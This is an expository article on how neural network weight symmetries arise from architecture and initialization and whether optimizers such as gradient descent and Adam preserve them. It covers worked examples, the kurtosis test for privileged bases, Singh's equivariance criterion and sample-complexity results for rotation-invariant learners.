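# How training breaks the symmetries of a randomly initialized neural network, and which analysis methods depend on them

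## Symmetries of a neural network and its random starting weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Different weights can produce the same function. For example, swapping two of the network's internal units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the output unchanged for every input. Such a change is called a symmetry of the network. Training usually starts from random weights, whose distribution has symmetries of its own, and it can preserve or destroy them. Whether they survive matters when analysing a trained network, because some methods assume that its internal coordinates are arbitrary, while others assume that each coordinate means something by itself.

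The simplest case is a network with two layers. It multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W₁, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation function, to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂, so that f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Two common choices of σ are tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of σ(W₁x) are the hidden units. Row i of W₁ holds the incoming weights of unit i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Most networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each unit's input, and this bias moves with its unit when the units are reordered.

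A transformer, the architecture of current language models, keeps a running vector called the residual stream for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks are two-layer networks like the one above. Every block takes its input from the residual stream through one set of weights and adds its output back through another. A normalization step before each block brings the vector to a standard size. Initialization sets all these weights to random numbers. Gradient training then repeatedly computes how the network's error changes with each weight and moves the weights a small step in a direction that lowers the error.

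### Three meanings of symmetry

A function symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) write this as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and x, where θ is the full set of weights and g is the change. The definition does not involve probability. The symmetry depends only on the architecture, so trained and untrained networks both have it.

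A distribution symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves their probability distribution the same, even though it alters any particular draw. For rotations (orthogonal changes of coordinates, which preserve all lengths and angles), *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) gives the condition as P(W⁰R) = P(W⁰) for every rotation R, where W⁰ is the starting weights. Suppose a 2-by-2 matrix is drawn as (0.3, −1.2; 0.8, 0.1), with a semicolon between the rows. Swapping the rows gives (0.8, 0.1; 0.3, −1.2), a different matrix that was equally likely, so the symmetry belongs to the distribution and not to any single network drawn from it. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, calls symmetries of the distribution "probabilistic", as opposed to "algebraic", and places initializations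 in that category.

An update rule is equivariant under a transformation g if applying g to the starting weights gives the same training run with g applied at every step. This means that one step U satisfies U(gθ) = gU(θ) for weights θ. A symmetry of the network's function does not guarantee equivariance. The running example in Kim (2026), *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, is attention's query and key matrices, which affect the computation only through their product. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged, but it halves the gradient of the enlarged matrix and doubles the gradient of the shrunken one. Under gradient descent, the original and rescaled networks therefore generally make different predictions after the first step.

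When all three properties hold for the same change g, the starts θ and gθ are equally likely, and applying g to the run from θ gives the run from gθ, so the end points are equally likely too. Training therefore preserves the symmetry of the distribution, although each trained network is a single draw from it and is not itself symmetric. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applies this to rotations: with Gaussian starting weights and gradient descent, training with a fixed rotation of the activations gives the same distribution of trajectories as training without it. If trained networks systematically favour their native axes (the coordinates in which the computer stores their activations), at least one of the three properties must fail for rotations. In *Do Words Matter*, Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) name two candidates for the small adapters they train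 on top of image models: starting weights from a uniform distribution, and the optimizer Adam, which rescales the step of each weight separately.

### Changes that leave the function alone

In a ReLU network with W₁ = (1, 2; 3, −1), W₂ = (1, 4) and the input x = (1, 1), the two hidden units receive 3 and 2. The output is 1·3 + 4·2 = 11.

Reordering the units means swapping the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂, which gives (3, −1; 1, 2) and (4, 1). The units now receive 2 and 3, and the output is again 4·2 + 1·3 = 11. This works because, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains, a function that acts on each entry in the same way gives the same result whether the entries are permuted before or after it is applied: Pσ(z) = σ(Pz). A layer with h units has h! such orderings. An attention block adds up the outputs of several parallel heads, so the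 heads can be reordered in the same way.

Flipping the signs of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights preserves the network's output only if the activation function is odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z). Tanh is odd, so negating the first row of W₁ and the first entry of W₂, which gives (−1, −2; 3, −1) and (−1, 4), leaves the output unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. They don't cancel with ReLU, because the first unit would receive −3, ReLU would turn that into 0, and the output would drop from 11 to 8.

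ReLU has a different symmetry, positive rescaling, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every c > 0. Doubling the first unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight gives (2, 4; 3, −1) and (½, 4), and the output is still ½·6 + 4·2 = 11. GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that many transformers use, lacks this property, so Kim leaves it out of the list of exact rescalings. SwiGLU, the activation in many newer models, multiplies two vectors entry by entry, only one of which has gone through a nonlinearity. The other vector is linear in its weights, so scaling those weights can be offset by inversely scaling the output matrix.

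An attention head's weights can be changed in many more ways without changing its output. The head turns each token's vector into a query q and a key k, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. If q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), then q·k = 5. Flipping both signs leaves the product at 5, and so does rotating both vectors by 90 degrees, to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3). More generally, the dot products stay the same if the query matrix is multiplied by any invertible matrix Λ and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of Λ. The value and output matrices have the same freedom. The head takes weighted averages of value vectors, which is a linear operation, so rotating the value vectors rotates their average in the same way, and the output matrix can undo the rotation.

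Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most recent language models use, removes most of the query-key symmetry. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score between two tokens then depends on their distance τ through a rotation R(τ) between the query and the key. A change of coordinates Λ must cancel at every distance, so it must commute with every R(τ). Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that when the speeds all differ, Λ cannot mix coordinates from different pairs and can only rotate and rescale the coordinates within each pair.

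Doubling the first coordinate of q = (1, 2) and halving the first coordinate of k = (3, 1) gives (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), whose dot product is still 5. But if RoPE rotates the key a quarter turn counterclockwise relative to the query, the original pair scores 5 and the altered pair scores 1, so the change is no longer a symmetry. For a head with 128 coordinates, the invertible matrices have 16,384 free parameters, while the changes that respect RoPE have 128. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for generic weights, the only changes that preserve an attention block with RoPE are those that respect RoPE, the value-output changes and the reordering of heads. The older sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position vector to the input, removes no symmetries.

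The remaining case is a rotation Q of the whole residual stream. This symmetry multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by Q and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of Q. Each block then performs the same computation on the same input as before, and adds a rotated version of its old output to the rotated stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Q does not have to pass through the nonlinearity, because it cancels before the nonlinearity and is applied again afterward. All blocks must share the same Q, or the additions would combine vectors written in different coordinates.

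Whether the network keeps this rotation symmetry then depends on the normalization step. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which depends only on its length, so RMSNorm of Qx equals Q times RMSNorm of x. In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and unequal gains break this equality. Folding the gains into the next matrix, where they become ordinary weights, restores it. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses such rotations to compress language models, does this before rotating. Standard LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, so a general rotation changes the function. For example, the subtraction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but if (1, 1) is first rotated by 45 degrees to (0, 1.41), the subtraction gives (−0.71, 0.71). *SliceGPT* (2024) builds the mean subtraction into the matrices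 that write to the stream, which turns a LayerNorm transformer into an RMSNorm transformer that computes the same function and has the full rotation symmetry.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) checked the residual symmetry on a trained model. They trained a 200-million-parameter transformer using a version of RMSNorm with a single scale for all coordinates, then multiplied its matrices by a random rotation. Rounding error raised the average loss, but by far less than the loss differs between training runs with different random seeds.

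### Gaussian and uniform starting weights

Common initializations draw each weight independently with mean zero and a variance that keeps activations at a steady size from layer to layer. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives the two usual variances for an m-by-n matrix as 2/(m + n) for the Xavier scheme and 2/n for the Kaiming scheme. Each scheme has a Gaussian and a uniform version, which have the same mean and variance but different symmetries.

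If the entries of a weight matrix W are independent Gaussians with variance s², the probability density of W is the product of the entries' densities. This product is proportional to exp(−‖W‖²/2s²), where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared entries. Multiplying W by a rotation on the left turns each column without changing its length, and multiplying on the right does the same to each row. Neither changes ‖W‖², so the density stays the same. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (2025) uses this two-sided invariance in a proof to rotate a learning problem into a simpler form without altering the distribution of the starting weights. Among distributions with independent entries, only the Gaussian has this property. A uniformly random orthogonal matrix, another standard start, also has it, but its entries are not independent.

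Weights drawn independently from the same uniform distribution centered on zero are spread evenly over a cube. In two dimensions, (w₁, w₂) is equally likely to fall anywhere in the square with corners (±1, ±1). Rotating the square 45 degrees clockwise moves the corner (1, 1) to about (1.41, 0), which is outside the original square. The only linear maps that take the cube onto itself are signed permutations, which can reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. A uniform distribution therefore singles out the coordinate axes before training begins. The effect is faint in a wide layer because each unit's input is a sum of many independent terms, and unless a few terms dominate, that sum is close to Gaussian whatever the weights' distribution.

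Setting the function symmetries beside the two distributions shows how little one implies about the other. "Rotate" here means a general rotation.

| Change to the weights | Same function? | Same Gaussian distribution? | Same uniform distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder hidden units | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flip the sign of a hidden unit | With tanh, not ReLU | Yes | Yes |
| Rescale a hidden unit | With ReLU, not tanh | No | No |
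| Rotate the hidden units | No | Yes | No |
| Rotate a head's value-output coordinates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rotate a head's query-key coordinates | Without RoPE; with it, only pair by pair | Yes | No |
| Rotate the residual stream | With RMSNorm, gains folded in | Yes | No |

Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the distribution of the starting weights because one row of the weight matrix now has a larger spread than the others. Rotating the hidden units changes the function, even though the weights keep the same Gaussian distribution.

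### Which axes are special by construction

Another calculation shows that rotating the hidden units can change the output of the earlier ReLU network. For the input x = (1, 0), the units receive (1, 3) and the output is 13. Suppose we rotate the units' inputs by 45 degrees before ReLU and rotate back afterwards. The vector (1, 3) becomes (−1.41, 2.83), ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, and rotating back gives (2, 2), so the output is 10 instead of 13.

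Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices A can pass through an elementwise activation σ, meaning that applying A before σ equals applying some matrix after it. If σ is the identity, every A qualifies. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only permutations do. For ReLU, permutations combined with positive rescalings qualify, and these are exactly the matrices that map the positive coordinate axes onto one another. The symmetries alone therefore determine the hidden-unit axes. Godfrey and colleagues also transformed the weights of one layer in a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation.

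Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *GaugeQuant* that SwiGLU also lacks rotation symmetry, since its elementwise nonlinearity and its entry-by-entry product each break it. The special axes come from acting on entries one at a time. An activation that only rescales the whole vector according to its length, σ(z) = c(‖z‖)z, has no special axes and commutes with every rotation.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that carries more structure than randomly rotated axes would. Hidden units after ReLU have one even before training, because activations are never negative along their native axes but often are along rotated ones. Blocks read from and write to the residual stream only through full matrices, so once the norm's gains are folded into those matrices, nothing in the architecture refers to the stream's individual coordinates. Elhage and colleagues explain that a strong signal in the stream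 should then point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each.

That expectation depends on more than the function symmetry. Rotated copies of a trained model's weights compute the same function, but training is not necessarily equally likely to produce them. Yao and colleagues accept this objection to their own framework, which requires a claim about a model to hold for every equivalent set of weights. They say, in effect, that the geometry of a model's actual weights is a fact about those weights, but one that depends on the training procedure too, and that it must recur across seeds and runs before anyone attributes it to more than a single run. This caution matters more inside attention heads than in the residual stream, because rescaling one pair of rotary coordinates in the keys and compensating in the queries changes the angles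 between keys without changing the residual stream or the output.

### Kurtosis as a test for preferred axes

Detecting a privileged basis in the residual stream requires a statistic that differs between special axes and arbitrary ones. A vector's length doesn't, because rotation preserves it. Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis. They treated the d coordinates of the activation vector at one token as a sample, computed the sample's kurtosis, and averaged over many tokens. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Fourth powers give great weight to extreme values, so kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3.

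The expected value is 3 because the Gaussian distribution is rotation invariant. This means that drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length one gives a random direction. If every feature the model represents points in a random direction, then each contributes a list of nearly Gaussian numbers to the activation vector, and their sum is also nearly Gaussian.

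Suppose a vector has 1,280 coordinates, the width of the model in their experiments. One coordinate equals 20, and the other 1,279 are standard Gaussian. The Gaussian coordinates add about 1,279 to the sum of squares and about 3 × 1,279 = 3,837 to the sum of fourth powers. The large coordinate adds 400 to the first sum and 160,000 to the second. Dividing both sums by 1,280 gives a variance of about 1.31 (the mean is too close to zero to matter) and an average fourth power of about 128. The kurtosis is 128/1.31², or about 74. The large coordinate accounts for less than a quarter of the vector's squared length but almost 98 percent of the sum of fourth powers.

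A random rotation keeps the vector's length the same, and the variance is still about 1.31. The rotation spreads the value 20 across all the coordinates, typically contributing 20/√1,280, or 0.56, to each. No coordinate stands out, the entries look Gaussian, and the kurtosis falls to about 3, give or take 0.14 for a single vector of this width. Since the rotation changed only the axes, the drop from 74 to 3 shows that the structure lay along the original ones. A smaller outlier is harder to detect this way, since a coordinate of 6 in place of 20 gives a kurtosis of only 3.8 before the rotation.

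A kurtosis of 3 is less conclusive than a kurtosis of 74. Elhage and colleagues note that each axis could carry its own feature and the kurtosis would still be 3 if the features' values were Gaussian. They consider this unlikely because they expect most features to be absent most of the time. Other distributions can also give 3. If every coordinate is 0 with probability two thirds, and √3 or −√3 with probability one sixth each, the variance is 1 and the average fourth power is 3, so the kurtosis is 3, even though looking at the three possible values would reveal the axes. Heavy tails in some coordinates can also offset light tails in others (a uniform distribution has kurtosis 1.8). The calculation handles each token separately, so it gives about 74 whether the large value is in the same coordinate for every token or in a new one each time.

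## Theory of which update rules preserve a symmetry

Neither Gaussian starting weights nor the architecture favours particular axes in the residual stream, so a kurtosis well above 3 in a trained model would mean that training had favoured some. Some optimizers can't do this. The proof is a short induction, and it also covers the reordering of hidden units and the rotation of attention heads.

### The invariance lemma

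Take a group of orthogonal transformations of the weights, such as all reorderings of a layer's hidden units or all rotations of the residual stream. Write θ₀ for the starting weights, θₜ for the weights after t steps, L for the training loss and U for the update rule. Suppose that for every g in the group

- gθ₀ has the same distribution as θ₀,
- L(gθ) = L(θ) for all weights θ, and
- U(gθ) = gU(θ) for all weights θ.

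Then gθₜ has the same distribution as θₜ at every step t.

The proof compares a run started from θ₀ with one started from gθ₀. If the second run is at gθₜ after t steps, its next position is U(gθₜ) = gU(θₜ) = gθₜ₊₁, so by induction it is at g times the first run's position at every step. The two starting points have the same distribution and both runs use the same rule, so θₜ and gθₜ have the same distribution. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses this induction for a more general statement, in which g transforms the training data along with the weights.

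U depends on the loss because an optimizer computes its step from the gradient. Differentiating L(gθ) = L(θ) gives gᵀ∇L(gθ) = ∇L(θ). If g is orthogonal, its transpose is its inverse, so ∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ), which means that g transforms the gradient in the same way as the weights. A gradient descent step with step size η from gθ therefore ends at gθ − ηg∇L(θ) = g(θ − η∇L(θ)), as the lemma requires. Rescaling a ReLU unit is not orthogonal, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

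Several common additions to gradient descent don't affect the result. Momentum is a running sum of past gradients, so it transforms the same way they do. With random batches, a function symmetry leaves the loss on every batch unchanged, so the two runs can use the same batches in the same order. Weight decay penalizes the squared length of the weights, which every orthogonal transformation preserves. Li and colleagues note that reorderings and sign flips preserve a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, but general rotations don't.

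### Adam's first step

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It scales the learning rate η by the first average divided by the square root of the second, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. At the first step, after Adam corrects for starting both averages at zero, they equal the gradient and its square. Ignoring the constant, each weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by η in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign, regardless of the gradient's size.

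Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Gradient descent moves them by −η(3, 4), while Adam moves them by −η(1, 1), equally far along both axes. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), gradient descent moves by −η(5, 0), which is its old step in the new coordinates. Adam moves by −η(1, 0). In the original coordinates, that step is −η(0.6, 0.8), which differs from −η(1, 1) in both direction and length. Adam's step can also change abruptly with the rotation. If a slightly different rotation made the gradient (5, 0.001), Adam would again move equally far along both axes.

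The difference between the steps can change what the model computes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the model's output is the dot product of two weight vectors a and b, and the loss is half the squared output. Both vectors start either at (1, 0) or, rotated by 45 degrees, at (0.71, 0.71). The output is 1 in each case. With η = 0.1, one gradient descent step reduces the output to 0.81 from either start, while one Adam step reduces it to 0.81 from the first start and 0.74 from the second.

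Adam is still equivariant under reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. If the gradient (3, 4) becomes (4, 3) or (−3, 4), Adam's step changes in the same way, because Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate and squaring removes the sign. This also holds at later steps. No other orthogonal transformation Q works in general. If the gradient points along a single axis, Adam's first step has length η along that axis, so equivariance would require the step after the transformation to be η times a column of Q, up to sign. Every entry of Adam's first step is 0, η or −η (ignoring the tiny constant), so every entry of that column must be 0, 1 or −1. Since the column has length one, exactly one entry is nonzero. The same argument applies to every axis, so Q is a signed permutation.

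### What the lemma implies for trained networks

Gradient descent and Adam are both equivariant under reordering hidden units, so the distribution of trained networks across runs keeps this symmetry. If unit 7 of a layer detects curves in 3 percent of runs, unit 12 also detects curves in 3 percent of runs. Both optimizers also preserve the symmetry under flipping the sign of a tanh unit.

Gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights preserves the rotation symmetry of the residual stream, so every rotated copy of a trained model is as likely as the model itself. The activation vector at any given token therefore points in a uniformly random direction, and the kurtosis of its coordinates should be close to 3, in individual models as well as on average over many. This prediction holds for any training data, because rotating the stream leaves the output unchanged for every input. Unusual token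 frequencies or heavy-tailed features may produce special directions in the stream, but under gradient descent those directions don't tend to line up with the native axes.

The prediction requires a normalization step with one gain shared by all coordinates. Separate learned gains break the rotation symmetry of the loss during training, so gradient descent could favour the native axes. Folding the gains into the next matrix restores the symmetry, but only in the finished model. The gains usually all start at one, so the network's function has the symmetry at first and may lose it as soon as the gains differ.

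Under Adam, the lemma guarantees only that training preserves symmetry under signed permutations of the residual stream. It doesn't predict how far the trained weights will depart from rotation symmetry, or whether they will develop large coordinates. Finding out requires training models, and runs that use SGD instead of Adam are the natural comparison.

### Singh's criterion

The Adam example suggests that an update rule breaks the symmetry when it treats each entry separately. Singh makes this precise for models in which two matrices A and B, each with k columns, affect the loss only through the product ABᵀ. An attention head's query and key matrices are an example when the model has no rotary encoding. For any orthogonal k × k matrix Q, replacing A and B with AQ and BQ leaves the product unchanged and turns the gradient G with respect to either matrix into GQ.

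Call an update rule memoryless if its step Φ(G) depends only on the current gradient. Singh proves that Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every orthogonal Q exactly when

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G,

where H is some matrix computed from GGᵀ alone. The theorem adapts an earlier result of Villar and colleagues on equivariant functions.

The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the rows of G. Rotating the rows by Q doesn't change them, since (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ. A rule with step H(GGᵀ)G therefore gives H(GGᵀ)GQ for the rotated gradient, which is the original step times Q.

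The proof of the converse starts with the directions orthogonal to every row of G. Reversing them leaves G unchanged, so by equivariance it also leaves the step Φ(G) unchanged, and the step has no component along them. Each row of the step is therefore a combination of the rows of G, so Φ(G) = XG for some matrix X. Two gradients with the same GGᵀ differ only by a rotation, and by equivariance the same X works for both, so X depends only on GGᵀ.

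For a gradient with the single row (3, 4), GGᵀ is the number 25, and the criterion allows only steps that are multiples of (3, 4). Adam's first step is a multiple of (1, 1), so Adam fails the criterion.

Gradient descent satisfies the theorem's condition, with H equal to a constant times the identity. Muon, applied directly to the gradient, satisfies it with H = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2), where the inverse root acts only on nonzero eigenvalues. In practice, Muon uses momentum and Shampoo accumulates GGᵀ and GᵀG over all past steps. The theorem doesn't cover rules with memory, so Singh checks these two separately. Momentum rotates with the gradient, so Muon's step does too. Shampoo's step is P^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4), where P and R are the accumulated GGᵀ and GᵀG. Rotation leaves P unchanged and turns R into QᵀRQ, so the new step is the old one times Q.

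Singh also proves that a fixed function applied to each entry separately can be equivariant only if it is linear. This excludes Adam and RMSProp, which divide each entry by its own gradient scale, and Lion, which takes the sign of each entry of an averaged gradient. The result doesn't cover Adafactor, which saves memory by estimating each entry's scale from the row sums and column sums of the squared gradients. But Adafactor isn't equivariant either. For example, the squared entries of G = (1, 0; 0, ½) have column sums of 1 and 0.25. Rotating each row of G by 45 degrees makes both column sums 0.625 and leaves the row sums unchanged, so Adafactor's scales, and therefore its steps, depend on the choice of coordinates.

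Adam preserves rotational symmetry if all weights share a single scale. Singh calls this version scalar-Adam. It divides by a quantity computed from the gradient's overall size, which rotation does not change.

A matrix that reads from the residual stream into a head can be rotated on both sides, by one rotation for the stream and another for the head. Gradient descent, momentum and Muon are equivariant under both rotations. A rule that gives each row its own fixed step size is equivariant under only one of them. The standard Muon recipe trains the embeddings and the output layer with Adam, which is not rotation-equivariant. Because the embeddings write to the residual stream and the output layer reads from it, a model trained this way has no guarantee of rotation symmetry in the stream, even though every matrix inside its blocks gets an equivariant update.

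### Tests on matrix recovery and attention

Singh tested nine optimizers on recovering a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random linear measurements, twice the matrix's number of degrees of freedom. The model is a product of two 40-by-40 matrices with very small random starting weights. Since a 40-by-40 matrix has 1,600 entries, infinitely many products fit the measurements exactly, and the optimizer determines which one the model reaches. The recovery error in the table is the distance between the fitted and hidden matrices, divided by the hidden matrix's norm and averaged over three seeds. Signum takes the sign of each entry of the momentum.

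| Optimizer | Equivariant under rotation? | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 |

The two groups don't overlap even in single runs. The worst equivariant run has an error of 0.313, and the best run in the other group has an error of 0.337. But Singh chose each optimizer's learning rate by its recovery error, and the separation doesn't hold at larger sizes. With twice as many steps, signum recovers the hidden matrix almost exactly at all five sizes from 64 to 256, while Shampoo, with an untuned setting, does worse than Adam at four of them. Singh also built an equivariant rule that does worse than Adam on the original problem, with an error of 0.61. Equivariance is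 therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good recovery.

This is probably because Adam differs from gradient descent in two ways. When the initial weights are small, gradient descent enlarges each direction of the matrix in proportion to its current size, so a few strong directions grow first and the solution tends to have low rank. Adam weakens this tendency by giving weak coordinates comparatively large steps, and it also breaks the rotation symmetry. To separate the two effects, Singh modified Adam to use one scale per row, which restores the symmetry but still lets step sizes differ between rows. This lowered the error from 0.570 to 0.461, about 30 percent of the way to scalar-Adam's 0.201.

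A more direct test keeps the problem fixed and changes only the coordinates of the starting weights. For twelve instances of the recovery problem, Singh applied either a signed permutation or a random dense rotation to both factors. Both kinds of change preserve the starting product and move the starting weights by nearly the same distance, about 1.4 times their own size. Under Adam, the dense rotations changed the final matrix by 33 percent on average, while the signed permutations changed it only by rounding error, so the size of the displacement does not explain the difference. Under gradient descent and scalar-Adam, neither kind of change had any effect beyond rounding error.

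However, the dense rotations didn't make Adam's solutions systematically better or worse. The average change in recovery error was −0.008, within the noise. This is expected with a Gaussian start, because rotated starting weights are as likely as the original ones. Adam's final matrix depends on the coordinates in any given run, but no choice of coordinates for the factors can be best on average.

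Singh then ran the comparison in a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, trained to add numbers modulo 47. Two copies initially computed the same function, but one had each head's query and key coordinates randomly rotated. Both received the same data in the same order. As a control, Singh trained a third copy with random noise of size 10⁻⁷ added to the original weights, to see how much tiny numerical differences grow on their own.

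Under Adam, after the first step, the rotated copy's outputs already differed from the original's by about 10,000 times as much as the noise copy's did. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the heads' attention scores (the products of the query and key weights) differed by 56 percent between the rotated copy and the original. These products don't depend on the head's internal coordinates, so the two had learned different attention patterns, not rotated versions of the same one. Their accuracies were still nearly identical. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated copy stayed as close to the original as numerical precision allowed. With Muon, the rotated copy drifted away from the original late in training, but the noise copy drifted just as far, which suggests numerical instability rather than a failure of equivariance.

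The first-step separation under Adam also appeared in a six-layer model trained on text and in low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrix products added to frozen weights. Basaran and colleagues had suspected that Adam breaks the rotation symmetry of such adapters. Singh's copies show that it can do so in a single update, but not how much a uniform starting distribution adds to the effect.

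### Data as a source of preferred directions

The data can break a rotation symmetry in the first layer under any optimizer, because that layer's weights multiply the input directly. Gaussian initial weights have no preferred direction in input space, but rotating W₁ on the input side changes the network's function, so the lemma's condition on the loss does not hold.

A linear model shows the effect after one step. Let the inputs x be standard Gaussian vectors and the target be the first coordinate, x₁. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the gradient at weights w is w − e₁, where e₁ is the unit vector along the first axis. One gradient descent step with learning rate η takes w₀ to (1 − η)w₀ + ηe₁. The distribution of the first term is still rotation-invariant, but the second term shifts the weights along the first axis by the same amount in every run.

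The task makes that axis special. Under gradient descent, applying a rotation R to all the inputs rotates the trained weights with them. Li and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks of any depth and width. If an input x becomes Rx and the first-layer weights W₁ become W₁R⁻¹, their product is still W₁x, so every later layer receives the same values. Only the first layer's starting distribution has to be rotation-invariant. With SGD and a Gaussian start, a network trained and tested on rotated data makes the same predictions, in distribution, as one that uses the original data. With Adam, the result holds for reorderings and sign flips of the input coordinates but not for general rotations.

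This equivariance is a disadvantage when the input coordinates are meaningful. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Neural networks trained by gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights are in this class. Ng proves that any such algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to n on some task with n input features where the label depends only on whether x₁ exceeds a threshold. When few features matter, logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of n. In Ng's experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, logistic regression with this penalty kept a low error with as many as 1,000 features. With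 a penalty on squared weights, which makes the algorithm rotationally invariant, the error approached the 50 percent of random guessing.

*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains that a rotationally invariant algorithm has the same loss on every rotated version of a task. On any one version, it can therefore do no better than the best possible algorithm would do if the rotation were random and unknown. A task with one relevant input coordinate becomes a task with one unknown relevant direction in n-dimensional space, and knowing that the direction is an axis no longer helps.

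Li and colleagues give a simple example. Each input has d coordinates, of which one is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. If the training set contains fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of the possible test inputs have their nonzero entry in a position where no training input had one. For such an input x, both x and −x are orthogonal to all the training inputs. Some orthogonal transformation therefore exchanges x and −x while leaving the training set unchanged, so an equivariant algorithm must predict the same label for both (or the same probabilities). Their true labels are opposite, so the algorithm is wrong on half of these inputs, and therefore on at least a quarter of all inputs.

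The paper's main theorem establishes a much larger gap. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with 2d coordinates, and the label depends on whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares. Every orthogonally equivariant algorithm needs on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error. A two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at many positions, needs a number that doesn't grow with d. The d² comes from the number of parameters in a rotation, since the equivariant algorithm is in effect learning the task in all its rotated forms. This bound doesn't apply to a fully connected network trained with Adam, but a weaker one follows from Adam's remaining symmetry under reordering. Any permutation-equivariant algorithm needs at least about d/10 examples on a task that is essentially telling adjacent bright pixels from pixels one step further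 apart.

More data doesn't remove the problem when labels are noisy. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of these algorithms in logistic regression, which holds even with more examples than input dimensions. It also proves upper bounds for a model that writes each weight as a product of two trainable numbers and is trained with early stopping. Plain gradient descent on this model isn't rotation-equivariant in the input coordinates, because each weight's step depends on the current size of its two factors. An architecture that handles coordinates one by one can therefore break the symmetry without Adam, as separate normalization gains can in the residual stream.

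All these bounds concern input coordinates, whose meaning the data fixes in advance. They suggest why an optimizer that depends on coordinates might help with such inputs, but they don't apply directly to the residual stream, whose coordinates have no meaning before training.

### Small rotations of the data under Adam

When both the data and the optimizer favor particular directions, the result of training depends on how those directions align. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett studied this in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025), using a two-dimensional classification task. One class forms a single cluster on the horizontal axis. The other forms two clusters on the opposite side, one above the axis and one below, so the best boundary between the classes is bent. They trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units and fixed output weights.

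On the original data, Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best one, and gradient descent learned a straight line. When DePavia and colleagues rotated the data by π/32 (5.6 degrees), gradient descent's line rotated with it, as equivariance requires. Adam now learned a straight line too, but it was worse than gradient descent's.

A simplified Adam that has no memory and uses only the sign of each gradient entry explains the change. For suitably placed clusters, rotating the data gives the two entries of each unit's gradient equal signs at every step. Each unit therefore always moves in the direction (1, 1) or always in the opposite direction, and its starting weights become negligible. The network learns to classify inputs by the sign of x₁ + x₂, whatever the rotation angle. The theorem's conditions become stricter as the angle shrinks. The 5.6-degree experiment falls outside them, but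 both Adam and the simplified version still reached the predicted line.

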